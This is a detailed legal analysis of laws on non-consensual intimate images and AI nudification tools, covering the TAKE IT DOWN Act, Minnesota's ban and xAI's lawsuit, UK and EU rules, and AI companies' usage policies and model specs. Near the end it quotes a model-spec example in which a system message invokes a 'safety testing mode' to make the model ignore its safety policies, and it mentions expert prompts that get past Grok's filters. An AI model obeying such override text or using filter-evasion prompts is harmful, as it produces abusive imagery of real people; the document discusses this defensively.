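Vermont's law excludes images taken "in a place where a person does not have a reasonable expectation of privacy". The state argued that this concerned where the complainant took the pictures. According to Justia's *Vermont v. VanBuren*, the court instead asked whether she could reasonably expect Coon, the man she sent them to, to keep them to himself. They were no longer in a relationship when she sent them, and the state had no evidence that he had promised confidentiality or that she had asked for it. The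 court upheld both the law and the dismissal of the charge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermont Supreme Court Reads Revenge Porn Law Narrowly* illustrates the result with a hypothetical in which Alice sends a nude picture to her ex, Bob, and his new girlfriend, Carol, can post it without breaking this law.

This is a large loophole, because people often send such pictures at the start of a relationship or after one ends, and few think to ask for confidentiality. It also seems odd to decide the case by what the complainant could expect of Coon when someone else posted the pictures.

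The federal offence for authentic images might produce a different result. It requires that the defendant "obtained or created" the image in circumstances where she should have known that the person shown expected privacy. A prosecutor could argue that reading someone else's private messages without permission meets this requirement. For digital forgeries, the Act replaces the expectation of privacy with a lack of consent to publication, so expectation of privacy is not an issue in case A, the nudified photograph.

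### The remaining federal elements

The federal offences for images of adults have two more elements. The image must not show something the person "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting, and what it shows must not be a matter of public concern.

Miers points out that "what is depicted" is ambiguous. If it means the scene, the element excludes only pictures of a scene that the person has already shown to the public. If it means the body parts, anyone who has ever sold nude pictures might lose protection for every later one, including a private photograph that an ex-boyfriend leaks. The first reading makes more sense, because the element is meant to exclude lawful pornography, and a performer who sells one scene has not given up her privacy elsewhere. But the wording also permits the second reading, and a defendant would argue for it.

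The Act does not define "public concern". Courts use the phrase for speech about political, social or other matters that concern the community, and for subjects of legitimate news interest. Eric Goldman, who added comments to Miers's article, raises what he calls the Anthony Weiner problem, after a politician who sent sexual messages to women. If the recipients could not show what he had sent them, he could have denied it. The public concern element should protect a recipient who shows such messages, but she would have to predict how a prosecutor and a court would apply it. The element can also help an abuser who claims that his former partner's job or local reputation makes her private pictures newsworthy.

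The Act's exceptions include good-faith disclosures to police and disclosures for legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes. The medical exception would cover the surgeon in case H, although the patient's consent already does. Another exception, which covers case G, protects anyone who publishes an intimate depiction "of himself or herself".

That last exception could create a serious loophole. A man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner has published an intimate depiction of himself. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* warns that the exception may shield people who act in bad faith, especially within intimate relationships. A court could limit the exception to images that show nobody else, since it would otherwise exempt one of the most common forms of the abuse that Congress wanted to stop. Congress could have made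 that limit explicit by adding the word "only".

The Act may also leave a loophole because it prohibits *publishing* an image online without defining the term. The Congressional Research Service notes that sending a picture to one person by email or direct message might not count as publishing. A former partner could still ruin a woman's career by sending a nude picture of her only to her employer.

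Few of these questions have reached a court. Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor, so much of his sentence presumably reflects other crimes. His threats also leave little doubt about his intent, so the case is a poor test of the Act's harder elements.

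### The 48-hour removal duty

The same Act requires platforms that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Most of the elements that narrow the crimes do not apply to this duty.

| Element | Crime, authentic image of an adult | Crime, forgery of an adult | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of consent | Replaced by expectation of privacy | Required | Stated in good faith by the requester |
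| Expectation of privacy | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Not voluntarily exposed | Required | Required | Only for images taken in public places |
| Not of public concern | Required | Required | Not required |
| Harm intended or caused | Required | Required | Not required |
| Exceptions for police, medicine and education | Yes | Yes | No |

Some differences between the criminal offense and the removal rule make sense. A victim wants the picture gone whether or not the poster meant to hurt her, and she cannot be expected to prove what he was thinking. The removal rule's lack of a public-concern element is harder to defend. If a woman posts explicit pictures to prove that a politician sent them, she may have committed no crime, yet the politician can still demand their removal because he appears in them and did not consent to publication.

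Before the Act passed, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups objected that the exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern appear in the criminal provisions but not in the removal system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation went further and argued that the removal duty could apply to any image with intimate or sexual content.

In his memorandum, Bond responds to both by arguing that the removal duty uses the definition of an intimate depiction from the 2022 civil action, and that the 2022 law's exceptions for public concern and commercial pornography therefore also apply to removals.

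He is right that the definition applies, and this answers the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection. A fully clothed kiss is not an intimate visual depiction, so a platform has no duty to remove an image of one. But his footnote places the exceptions in a separate part of the 2022 law, the part that limits the right to sue. The other groups have the better reading because the Act borrows the definition of a term, and the exceptions are not in that definition.

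The state rulings do not settle whether this duty is constitutional. The Congressional Research Service identifies it as the main difference between the federal Act and the state laws that courts have upheld. A civil duty is still subject to the First Amendment. When Casillas argued that Minnesota should have used civil remedies instead of a criminal law, the court replied that the Constitution limits both in the same way.

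### Will platforms remove too much?

Critics predict that platforms will remove many lawful pictures. Goldman points out that a platform has 48 hours to find the picture and decide whether it is intimate, whether it shows the person who sent the request, whether that person consented and whether the First Amendment protects it. In that time it must also look for identical copies, some of which may appear in a different context, such as a still in a documentary. Goldman expects most platforms to skip these checks and delete everything at once, which would let anyone suppress a picture by complaining about it.

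Miers worries especially about political speech. President Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself, and some people took this as a reference to an AI-generated video of him kissing Elon Musk's feet. Feet are not on the federal list of body parts, so a platform that applied the definition correctly would leave the video up, but Miers argues that a platform short of time may not check.

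The wording of removal forms can add to the problem. The form on Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* invites requests about images showing someone "in an intimate context". That phrase could include a picture of a woman in pyjamas on her bed, which the Act does not cover.

Supporters reply that platforms left to themselves removed too little. Bond cites the testimony of Anna McAdams, whose daughter appeared in nude images that a classmate had made with AI. Snapchat took nearly nine months to remove the images, despite repeated requests. Bond argues that the harm to victims far outweighs a theoretical risk to lawful pornography.

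That is a strong argument for a deadline, but it does not explain why the law gives the person who posted a picture no right to appeal. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the American Action Forum, a think tank, suggested adding that right. One possible reason for leaving it out, according to The Regulatory Review, is that a formal dispute could distress a victim further. Letting the poster appeal only to the platform, while the picture stays offline, would reduce that risk.

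Copying US copyright law's safeguards against false takedown notices might not achieve much. Senders must declare under penalty of perjury that they have authority to send a notice, but Goldman knows of no prosecutions for false declarations, and he calls the right to sue over bogus notices "a complete failure".

The Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but an abuser who crops or mirrors the picture can argue that the new version is not identical. The victim may then have to send another request. The Act also does not require platforms to ban people who keep uploading such pictures.

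### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty in May 2026. Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement* reports that the agency wrote to major platforms to remind them of the law. In its guidance to businesses, the FTC (2026) said that it was investigating violations and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation.

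The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying that the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images from their platforms. The letters did not object to the tools themselves, which the Act does not ban.

The Act leaves open whether the removal duty covers fakes. These letters suggest that the agency thinks it does, since nudification tools produce fakes and the warnings would otherwise make little sense. Courts may disagree, but a platform that ignores requests to remove fakes now risks an investigation.

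Miers predicted that the FTC would spare Musk's companies and pursue small sites, particularly those serving LGBTQ+ users. Nudification companies are not the kind of target she predicted, but 12 letters are too few to show how the agency will choose its cases. As of autumn 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the removal duty, so no court has had to decide what counts as reasonable compliance.

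Enforcement so far provides little information about wrongful removals, because the FTC's complaint system is not designed to find them. The FTC set up a website for reports about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no removal process. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which encourages victims to use the site when a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. People whose lawful pictures a platform has deleted have no equivalent place to complain, so even if the critics' prediction is correct, the complaints will mostly show where platforms removed too little.

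## Bans on nudification tools and the Minnesota case

The nudification companies that received the FTC's warning letters could go on selling their tools as long as they removed images on request. In 2026 Minnesota, the United Kingdom and the European Union all passed laws against the tools themselves. Minnesota's law has faced the most detailed legal challenge so far, a lawsuit by xAI, the maker of Grok, to block it.

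### From the image to the tool

A law against fake intimate images can prohibit publishing an image, making one, or supplying the tool. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only to publication, so it does not cover a man who makes fake nudes of his friends and keeps them on his laptop. When ministers proposed a ban on the tools, British law already had separate offences for creating and requesting such images, as Hanson and Levitt explained in their letter.

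Minnesota legislators heard from three women whose pictures the same man had nudified. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, had considered him a close friend for over 20 years. She testified that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account, and had done the same to more than 80 other women.

The Minnesota Attorney General's brief defending the law gives practical reasons for banning the tool. A removal law helps only if someone finds the image and the platform has a process for removing it. A criminal law works only if the police can identify the offender and the state can bring them to court, and legislators had heard that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The brief compares such laws to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It also argues that the tool injures the victim's dignity as soon as it makes the image, even if only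 the user sees it.

The disadvantage of acting this early is that much less is known. A court looking at a published image can find out who is in it, whether she agreed and what the publisher intended, but a company designing a tool knows none of this about pictures its users have not yet requested. Drafters of a tool ban therefore have to drop the elements that depend on those facts, as Minnesota did with consent and intent, or write new ones about the tool.

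### What Minnesota's law prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" images with it or nudifying images on their behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill opposed it, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026.

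The law imposes civil rather than criminal penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use", and the person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages. The text counts uses of the tool, so if a user makes one image and a million people look at it, their views don't increase the penalty. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* instead takes the law to impose a fine every time someone accesses a deepfake, which could make the fines for one viral image ruinous.

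To nudify an image is to alter or generate it so that it shows "an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable individual. The result must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual. A person is identifiable if anyone, including that person, can recognise them from the image, or if personal information displayed with the image identifies them. This protects a woman whose face is cropped out but whose name is in the caption. It also means a company's liability could depend on a caption a user writes after leaving its website.

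The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal sexual conduct code, which lists the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". That list suits a law about sexual touching, because a stranger touching someone's inner thigh is serious even through clothing. But inner thighs are often visible in photographs of people in short shorts. The list also covers case B, the bikini edit, which the federal list normally leaves out. The words "of a human being" may extend it to a man's bare chest.

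The list names body parts without requiring that they be uncovered, so the law's scope depends on what "depict" means. If a photograph of a woman in a jumper already depicts her breasts, no edit of it could nudify them, so a court would have to read "depict" as "show uncovered". Even then, someone who removes the top from a bikini picture a woman has posted of herself could argue that the original already showed most of each breast. A court would probably reject this argument. But if the edit changes only her pose, it exposes no new part and the law does not apply, however degrading the pose.

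### The exemption for skill

A draft amendment on the Minnesota House of Representatives website would have covered only intimate parts created with artificial intelligence, machine learning or automated algorithms. The enacted law does not mention AI. It exempts any service that requires a user's "technical skill" to nudify an image. The law defines that skill as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human creator.

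Minnesota's skill test improves on the AI clause in one respect. It covers a website where hired retouchers make fakes by hand, because the customers need no skill, while a definition limited to AI would miss it. The exemption for programs that require skill is meant to protect ordinary photo-editing software. But many of these programs now have generative features, and if one can undress a person at the click of a button, it no longer requires skill.

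The exemption may also help a chatbot with good safeguards. If Grok refused every plain request for nudification and only an expert could find a prompt that got past its filters, xAI could argue that its service requires technical skill. That reading would reward companies for building strong filters, but a company might lose the exemption without changing its product if the expert posted the prompt online for anyone to paste in.

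If the tool works automatically, the law probably treats the eight test cases as follows.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, nudified photograph | Inside | The edit adds intimate parts and looks real |
| B, bikini | Inside | The edit exposes the inner thighs and part of the breasts |
| C, head covering | Outside | Hair is not an intimate part |
| D, shirtless politician | Doubtful | A man's chest may not be a "breast" |
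| E, nude caricature | Outside | It fails the realism test |
| F, invented adult | Outside | There is no identifiable individual |
| G, editing one's own photograph | Inside, if it exposes a new part | Consent makes no difference |
| H, surgeon's preview | Inside if made from a clothed photograph | A nude clinical photograph already shows the part |

### Does an image made from text have an original?

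A user might type an actress's name and ask for a realistic nude without uploading a photograph. The law compares the result with "an original unaltered image or video", but this picture may not have one.

The state could argue that any real photograph of the actress counts as an original, since the law refers to "an" original, not "the" original. It could also argue that the word "generated" would be pointless if the law covered only edits. On this reading, the law covers nearly every realistic nude of a real person, because a clothed photograph of that person almost always exists.

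xAI could reply that calling something an "original" implies that someone made a new version of it. The word "generated" would still have a use, because an AI editor that receives a photograph often generates a whole new picture from it. The attorney general's brief helps xAI here. It assures the court that, where a woman has covered her breasts in public, the ban takes effect only when Grok nudifies a photograph of her. The brief also points out that courts hearing a facial challenge must consider any limiting interpretation that the enforcing agency offers, which would make it awkward for the state to argue for a wider one later.

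The more natural reading is that the law requires a source photograph, but this leaves a loophole for images of people whom a model can depict from a name alone, mostly celebrities and politicians. A user generally needs a photograph of a private person to make a convincing fake of them, and the law applies when one is used.

### xAI's overbreadth arguments

xAI argues that the law restricts so much lawful expression that the court should strike it down entirely. The state answers that xAI has given no figures for the lawful images at stake, while its own figures for unlawful ones are enormous. By xAI's count, it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. Since *Hansen* requires a lopsided ratio of unconstitutional to lawful applications, the missing figures are a real weakness in xAI's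 case.

One of its complaints is that the law covers pictures without nudity, such as those of people in swimwear. The state replies that the law is meant to stop people from being shown with intimate parts they chose not to present in that picture, not to prevent nudity. A competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo chose to appear that way, unlike a man photographed in a suit and edited into a Speedo.

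That purpose is coherent and fits the case of the women whom Grok users depicted in bikinis, but the law's wording does not mention choice. If a shopper uploads a photograph of herself to see how a swimsuit would look, the shop's tool exposes her inner thighs just as Grok would. The shop could owe a penalty even though she chose to be shown that way.

In a footnote, the state suggests that Minnesota's courts could narrow the meaning of "intimate part", and that if the meaning is unclear, the federal court should ask the state's supreme court to interpret it. The law names the inner thigh as an intimate part, so it is hard to see how any court could exclude it. A court could limit the law to bare or sexually posed bodies, but the law would then not cover many bikini edits, and the state's argument about the Speedo would no longer describe the law.

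### Parody and other valuable works

The law has no exception for works of political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value. xAI's examples of such works include a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman and a picture that turns Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker and former New Jersey Governor Chris Christie into sumo wrestlers.

The state makes two replies that are hard to reconcile. It argues that the law restricts only the automatic tool and that satirists can still create such pictures with a program like Photoshop. It also argues that the ban "fully exempts parody and satire", because parody cannot meet the realism test. If parody were fully exempt, satirists could use Grok and would not need Photoshop.

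For the claim about parody, the state relies partly on *Kohls v. Ellison*, the case about Minnesota's election deepfake law. But that law's realism test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the recording shows someone's actual speech or conduct, while the nudification law's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs to the individual. Viewers would know that Pritzker and Christie didn't take up sumo wrestling, but some could easily believe that the bare thighs and buttocks in the picture are the two men's own, perhaps copied from beach photographs. The picture would then meet the nudification law's test even though viewers recognized it as a parody.

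The same wording closes a gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The picture of the naked woman on the dragon was a doubtful case under the federal test because the scene is absurd. Minnesota's law covers it because the test is whether the body seems to be hers, regardless of the scene. A drafter who wants this protection for victims cannot also rely on the realism test to exempt parody, and would need a separate exception. Abusers could claim that exception as a defense, though a drafter could limit it to public figures and exclude sexual images.

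The test also depends on what the reasonable person knows. Everyone who uses a nudification app knows that the app invented the body, so if the reasonable person knew this too, no such app would break the law. The test must therefore assume a viewer who doesn't know where the image came from. But a company could inform that viewer by printing "AI-generated" across every picture. The judges in *Kohls* treated a label as enough to make a video unrealistic, so the precedent the state favours may give nudification companies an easy way to avoid the ban. A court could prevent this by holding that "so realistic" refers to how the body looks, regardless of any label on the image.

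The Photoshop reply is at least consistent with the statute, but it makes lawful satire depend on a skill that most people lack. The state adds that a Photoshop image is easier to recognise as fake, but that depends on who made it, and skilled editors fooled people long before image generators existed.

### Consent and strict liability

xAI also objects that the law covers people who agree to have their images nudified. The state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one. It borrows the argument from *Green v. Department of Justice*, a case about a federal ban on breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The challengers there gave the example of a teacher who wanted to extract a clip for her class, and the court answered that she could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button.

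A camera is an adequate substitute in case G, but not always in case H. For example, a patient considering breast reconstruction wants to see how her body would look after surgery, which a camera cannot show. The law may prohibit the surgeon's software from making that preview from a clothed photograph, depending on how much skill the software takes to use.

Legislators still have a good reason to leave consent out of a ban. A tool cannot reliably check it, and a ban that applied only without consent would encourage companies to add a box for users to tick. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, told Minnesota legislators that fewer than half of the nudification apps in one study included a question about consent. An exception for medical providers would have protected surgeons without relying on the word of anonymous users.

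The law's lack of a scienter element may be harder to defend. A company can break the law without knowing what a user has done, even if it forbids nudification and enforces that rule. If users made a million attempts to nudify photographs and a company's filters stopped 99.9% of them, the remaining 1,000 images would expose the company to penalties of up to $500 million. A small developer could hardly rely on the attorney general to seek less than the maximum.

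The state replies that xAI plainly knows how to identify illegal uses and "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". This is a fair reply to xAI, but it doesn't answer the overbreadth argument, because the court considers everyone the law affects, including companies that have had no warning of a problem. The large number of accounts xAI suspended is also ambiguous evidence, since it suggests both that abuse was common and that the company was acting against it.

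A court could soften the rule by holding that a company does not "allow" what it takes serious steps to prevent. However, the law separately forbids a service to nudify an image "on behalf of a user", and that clause does not contain the word "allow". An image generator that carries out a nudification request might violate that clause however good its filters are.

xAI's case is strongest when these features are combined. A broad list of body parts would matter less if consenting users were exempt, and strict liability would matter less if the law covered only nudity. As enacted, a company that offers virtual swimwear fitting to willing customers risks a large penalty each time the tool does what it was built to do.

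### Is the tool speech?

The state does not want the court to reach these arguments. It says that the law regulates conduct, namely whether a product may have a certain feature, and compares Grok's editing feature to lock picks, DVD decryption software and computer code for printing guns. It also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because xAI describes Grok Imagine, its image generator, as a tool with which users create pictures. The state adds that xAI cannot speak for those users, since it forbids them to nudify real people and has sued some who did.

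The comparison with decryption is imperfect. Decryption software works the same way on a comedy and a documentary, so a court can identify it without watching either. To decide whether a tool has nudified someone, a court must look at what the picture shows. The state responds that a law can require some examination of speech and still be content-neutral, and that the Supreme Court has said nudity is not inherently expressive. But the state's defence of the swimwear rule depends on what a picture conveys about the person in it, which sounds much more like a concern about content.

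Treating the images as the users' speech creates another difficulty for the state. Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for users' posts, still applies because Minnesota's law expressly preserves it. The state quotes an appeals court's remark in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019) that tools for communicating other people's content are "not content in and of themselves", but section 230 protected the company in that case. xAI can claim the same protection if Grok's images are its users' speech, and it has a better claim to be speaking if the images are its own.

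In July, a speaker on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota probably had a stronger case than California, whose election deepfake law restricted political speech. That seems right for the typical nudified photograph, though less clearly so for the sumo wrestlers. Courts have upheld bans on sharing real intimate images, including Minnesota's in *Casillas*, and a convincing fake can do similar damage.

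### The rulings so far

No court has decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI sued on 27 July 2026 and asked for a temporary restraining order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank (2026) denied the request in an *Order* of 31 July. He reasoned that xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law suggested that the harm was not immediate.

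In a statement filed on 18 August, the US Justice Department argued that Minnesota's nudification ban reaches further than federal law but took no position on whether to block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

On 4 September Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the lawsuit. He held that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favoured the state. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for the state's pending motion to dismiss the case. In its press release *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office said the law "banning the publication of AI-nudified images" remained in effect. The law does not ban publication, so the office that enforces it misdescribed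 it as a ban on images.

The Eighth Circuit then paused the law on 2 October while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relies on CBS Minnesota, adds that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts consider a challenger's chance of winning when they grant such injunctions, so the judges may have doubts about the law, or they may just have disagreed with Frank about the harm to xAI. The courts do not appear to have ruled on the appeal or the motion to dismiss by early December.

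The law had some effect before the pause. xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in the state by the September ruling. This could support an argument by the state that compliance is easy, or one by xAI that the law takes lawful features away from users.

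### The British and European bans

The section *Purported intimate image generators* of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence more broadly, as covering a tool or service that "can generate or facilitate" such images. Almost any capable image generator can produce such images if its filters fail, whereas the Act's phrase "for use as" suggests that intended use matters.

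RAINN quoted one app's advertising slogan, "Undress Any Girl You Want", to Minnesota legislators. That app would easily meet the British wording, but a general chatbot that sometimes edits photos to undress people might not. A company could try to evade a purpose test by selling a nudification app as a fashion editor. Prosecutors would then need other evidence of its purpose, such as the company's messages or what most customers used the app for.

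It is unclear whether the British offence is in force. Parliament passed the Act on 29 April, and the law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), gave 29 June as the date it would take effect. But parts of a British Act often take effect on different dates, and the Act's offence of sharing semen-defaced images was not yet in force in July.

The EU's ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament. The European Commission had not proposed it.

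The EU rule treats dedicated and general-purpose tools differently. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it prohibits an AI system if non-consensual intimate material is its intended purpose, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A one-off result that nobody can reproduce does not make the system unlawful. If a known prompt reliably produces such material, the provider has to show that its safeguards were still adequate.

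| | Minnesota | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of law | Civil | Criminal | Product regulation |
| What makes a tool unlawful | It lets users nudify without substantial skill | It is made or supplied for use as a generator of fake intimate images | Its purpose is abusive, or abuse is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate |
| Effect of good safeguards | Little, unless evading them takes skill | May help to show an innocent purpose | May make a general-purpose tool lawful |
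| Status in early December 2026 | Paused | Enacted, but possibly not yet in force | Applies |

The European wording avoids the harshest result of Minnesota's strict liability, since a provider with good filters does not owe a penalty for each failure. But its general standard is still undefined. "Adequate" could mean blocking plain requests or resisting weeks of attempts by experts. A firm that wants certainty will have to wait for guidance or the first enforcement decisions.

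AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the EU ban as also depending on consent, since it covers intimate images that a system generates without the person's explicit consent. That should permit the surgeon's preview and the woman's edits to her own photograph. But the seller of a nudification app can also claim that the app's intended purpose is to serve consenting adults, and regulators will have to decide how far to accept a ticked box as evidence of consent.

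The EU text also excludes some edits to existing material. According to Cuatrecasas, an edit is not "manipulation" if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexually explicit activity shown. Brightening a nude photograph is therefore allowed, and moving a naked sunbather into a humiliating but not explicitly sexual pose may be too. Minnesota left much the same gap by covering only edits that expose new parts of the body.

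## How AI usage policies and model specs define the same content

Under the EU's ban, a general-purpose image tool can stay lawful if its provider has taken adequate safety measures, which usually start with the company's written rules. A company has far more freedom than a legislature in wording its rules, because the First Amendment does not bind it. It has to write rules both for customers, who agree to a usage policy, and for a model, which it trains to follow a model spec.

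### One document for customers, another for the model

OpenAI publishes both a usage policy and a model spec. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) explains that the spec leaves some harmful uses to the usage policy because they depend on what people do with content after the model has produced it, which the model cannot detect. For example, a nude picture that a woman makes of herself becomes abuse when someone else posts it without her consent, and no instruction to the model could have prevented that.

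A customer who breaches the usage policy can lose their account. A model that misreads its spec wrongly refuses a request or fulfills one it should have refused. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* distinguishes between the two by stating that its automatic safeguards may block an output even when the request broke no rule, so users can't infer from a refusal that the policy forbids their request.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a core reason for publishing the spec is to let people outside the company understand and influence how its models behave. The text changes often. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, reports that a revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The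 revision also changed some default behaviours, so rules in the October 2025 version may no longer apply as worded. That version is still a useful example of how a company can turn a prohibition into instructions for a model.

### The definitions, element by element

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, use a single phrase to prohibit "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". A separate clause prohibits using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Anthropic prohibits creating, distributing, threatening to share or facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery. Its ban covers AI-generated material and "tools designed to produce it".

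| Element | TAKE IT DOWN Act, forgeries of adults | OpenAI, intimate content | OpenAI, likeness | Anthropic, intimate imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is depicted | An identifiable individual | Not stated | A real person | Not stated |
| What is shown | Listed body parts, sexual fluids or sexual conduct | "Intimate", undefined | Anything | "Intimate", undefined |
| How real it looks | Indistinguishable from an authentic image | Not stated | Real enough to confuse people | Not stated |
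| Consent | Must be absent | Must be absent | Must be absent | Must be absent |
| Harm intended or caused | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Exceptions | Police, medicine, education and others | Case by case, with OpenAI's approval | Case by case, with OpenAI's approval | None stated in the clause |

Both intimate-content clauses are general standards with hardly any elements, and as criminal laws they would probably be void for vagueness. A customer has less at stake than a criminal defendant, and OpenAI lets people appeal if they think it has enforced a policy wrongly.

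OpenAI's likeness clause covers much of what a definition of "intimate" would otherwise have to cover. A realistic bikini edit (case B) or a picture with the head covering removed (case C) can violate the clause whether or not swimwear or hair counts as intimate. But the clause protects people against deception. If the user prints "AI-generated" across the bikini picture, it no longer confuses anyone about its authenticity, and someone has to decide whether a bikini is intimate.

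Anthropic's policy also forbids using its products to shame, humiliate or harass individuals. A man who edits a colleague's headscarf out of a photo to mock her breaks this rule whether or not the result counts as "intimate", because the rule covers humiliating her regardless of how much of her the picture shows. Read literally, the rule also covers a good deal of political caricature, which is often meant to humiliate politicians. The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" only in its clause on impersonation, so the exemption may not help the caricaturist in case E.

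The invented adult in case F can't give or withhold consent, so the intimate-content clauses don't cover her. Anthropic separately bans sexually explicit content, listing depictions of sex acts, fetish content, incest, bestiality and erotic chats. Plain nudity is not listed, but the word "includes" means the list isn't exhaustive. OpenAI's usage policy has no general ban on sexual content for adults and leaves the matter to its model spec.

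An earlier Anthropic policy defined explicit content partly by its purpose, covering pornography and material meant for sexual gratification. A purpose test exempts an anatomy diagram without a separate exception, but whoever applies it has to guess why someone wants the content. Anthropic's current list is easier to apply, but taken literally it covers a love scene in a serious novel. Google's policy, as revised in December 2024, also used a purpose test, and it let Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Google decided when to make an exception, so a user couldn't claim one simply by calling something art. xAI's ban on pornographic depictions of real people, in force during the Grok episode, was another general standard.

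In 2025 Anthropic stated that its model, Claude, produced no images or video, so Claude could not itself nudify anyone. It could still write the software for a nudification app or draft a message threatening to release someone's pictures, and Anthropic's clause on intimate images covers both. The clause's phrase "tools designed to produce it" is a purpose test like the one in the British offence and has the same weakness.

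All these clauses on intimate images of adults depend on consent. They therefore don't cover the woman editing her own photograph (case G) or the surgeon (case H), though Minnesota's law can cover both. For minors, the companies' bans apply regardless of consent, and *Ashcroft* does not limit them. OpenAI bans the sexualisation of anyone under 18 and covers abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated". Anthropic applies the same age limit in every country and extends its ban to fiction and roleplay.

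### Root rules, defaults and classes of content

A model can receive conflicting instructions from several people, so OpenAI's spec gives each instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the spec and its detailed policies, and nothing in a conversation can override them. Only OpenAI sets system rules. Developers are the businesses that build products on the model, and users are the people who talk to it. Guidelines are defaults that a user can override implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

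Until September 2025, OpenAI's spec gave its own top rules the same authority as system messages. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) explain that the company then placed those rules above system messages to make clear which rules nobody could override. In the spec's example, a system message puts the model in a "safety testing mode" and tells it to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse to write sexual content about a minor.

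OpenAI says it limits root rules to those it considers necessary for the whole range of people who use its models, because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure. It prefers to place instructions at the lowest level it can, to avoid being paternalistic. It writes down the defaults because this makes the model's behaviour more predictable than having the model work them out from broad principles each time.

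The 2025 spec then sorted disallowed content into three classes.

| Class | Examples | When the model may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never |
| Restricted | Detailed weapon instructions, private personal data | Only when transforming material the user supplied |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore | In suitable contexts, or when transforming material the user supplied |

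Even in the first class, the model may discuss the subject in non-graphic sex education and handle a survivor's non-graphic account of abuse. Without these exceptions, it would refuse to help some of the people the rule is meant to protect.

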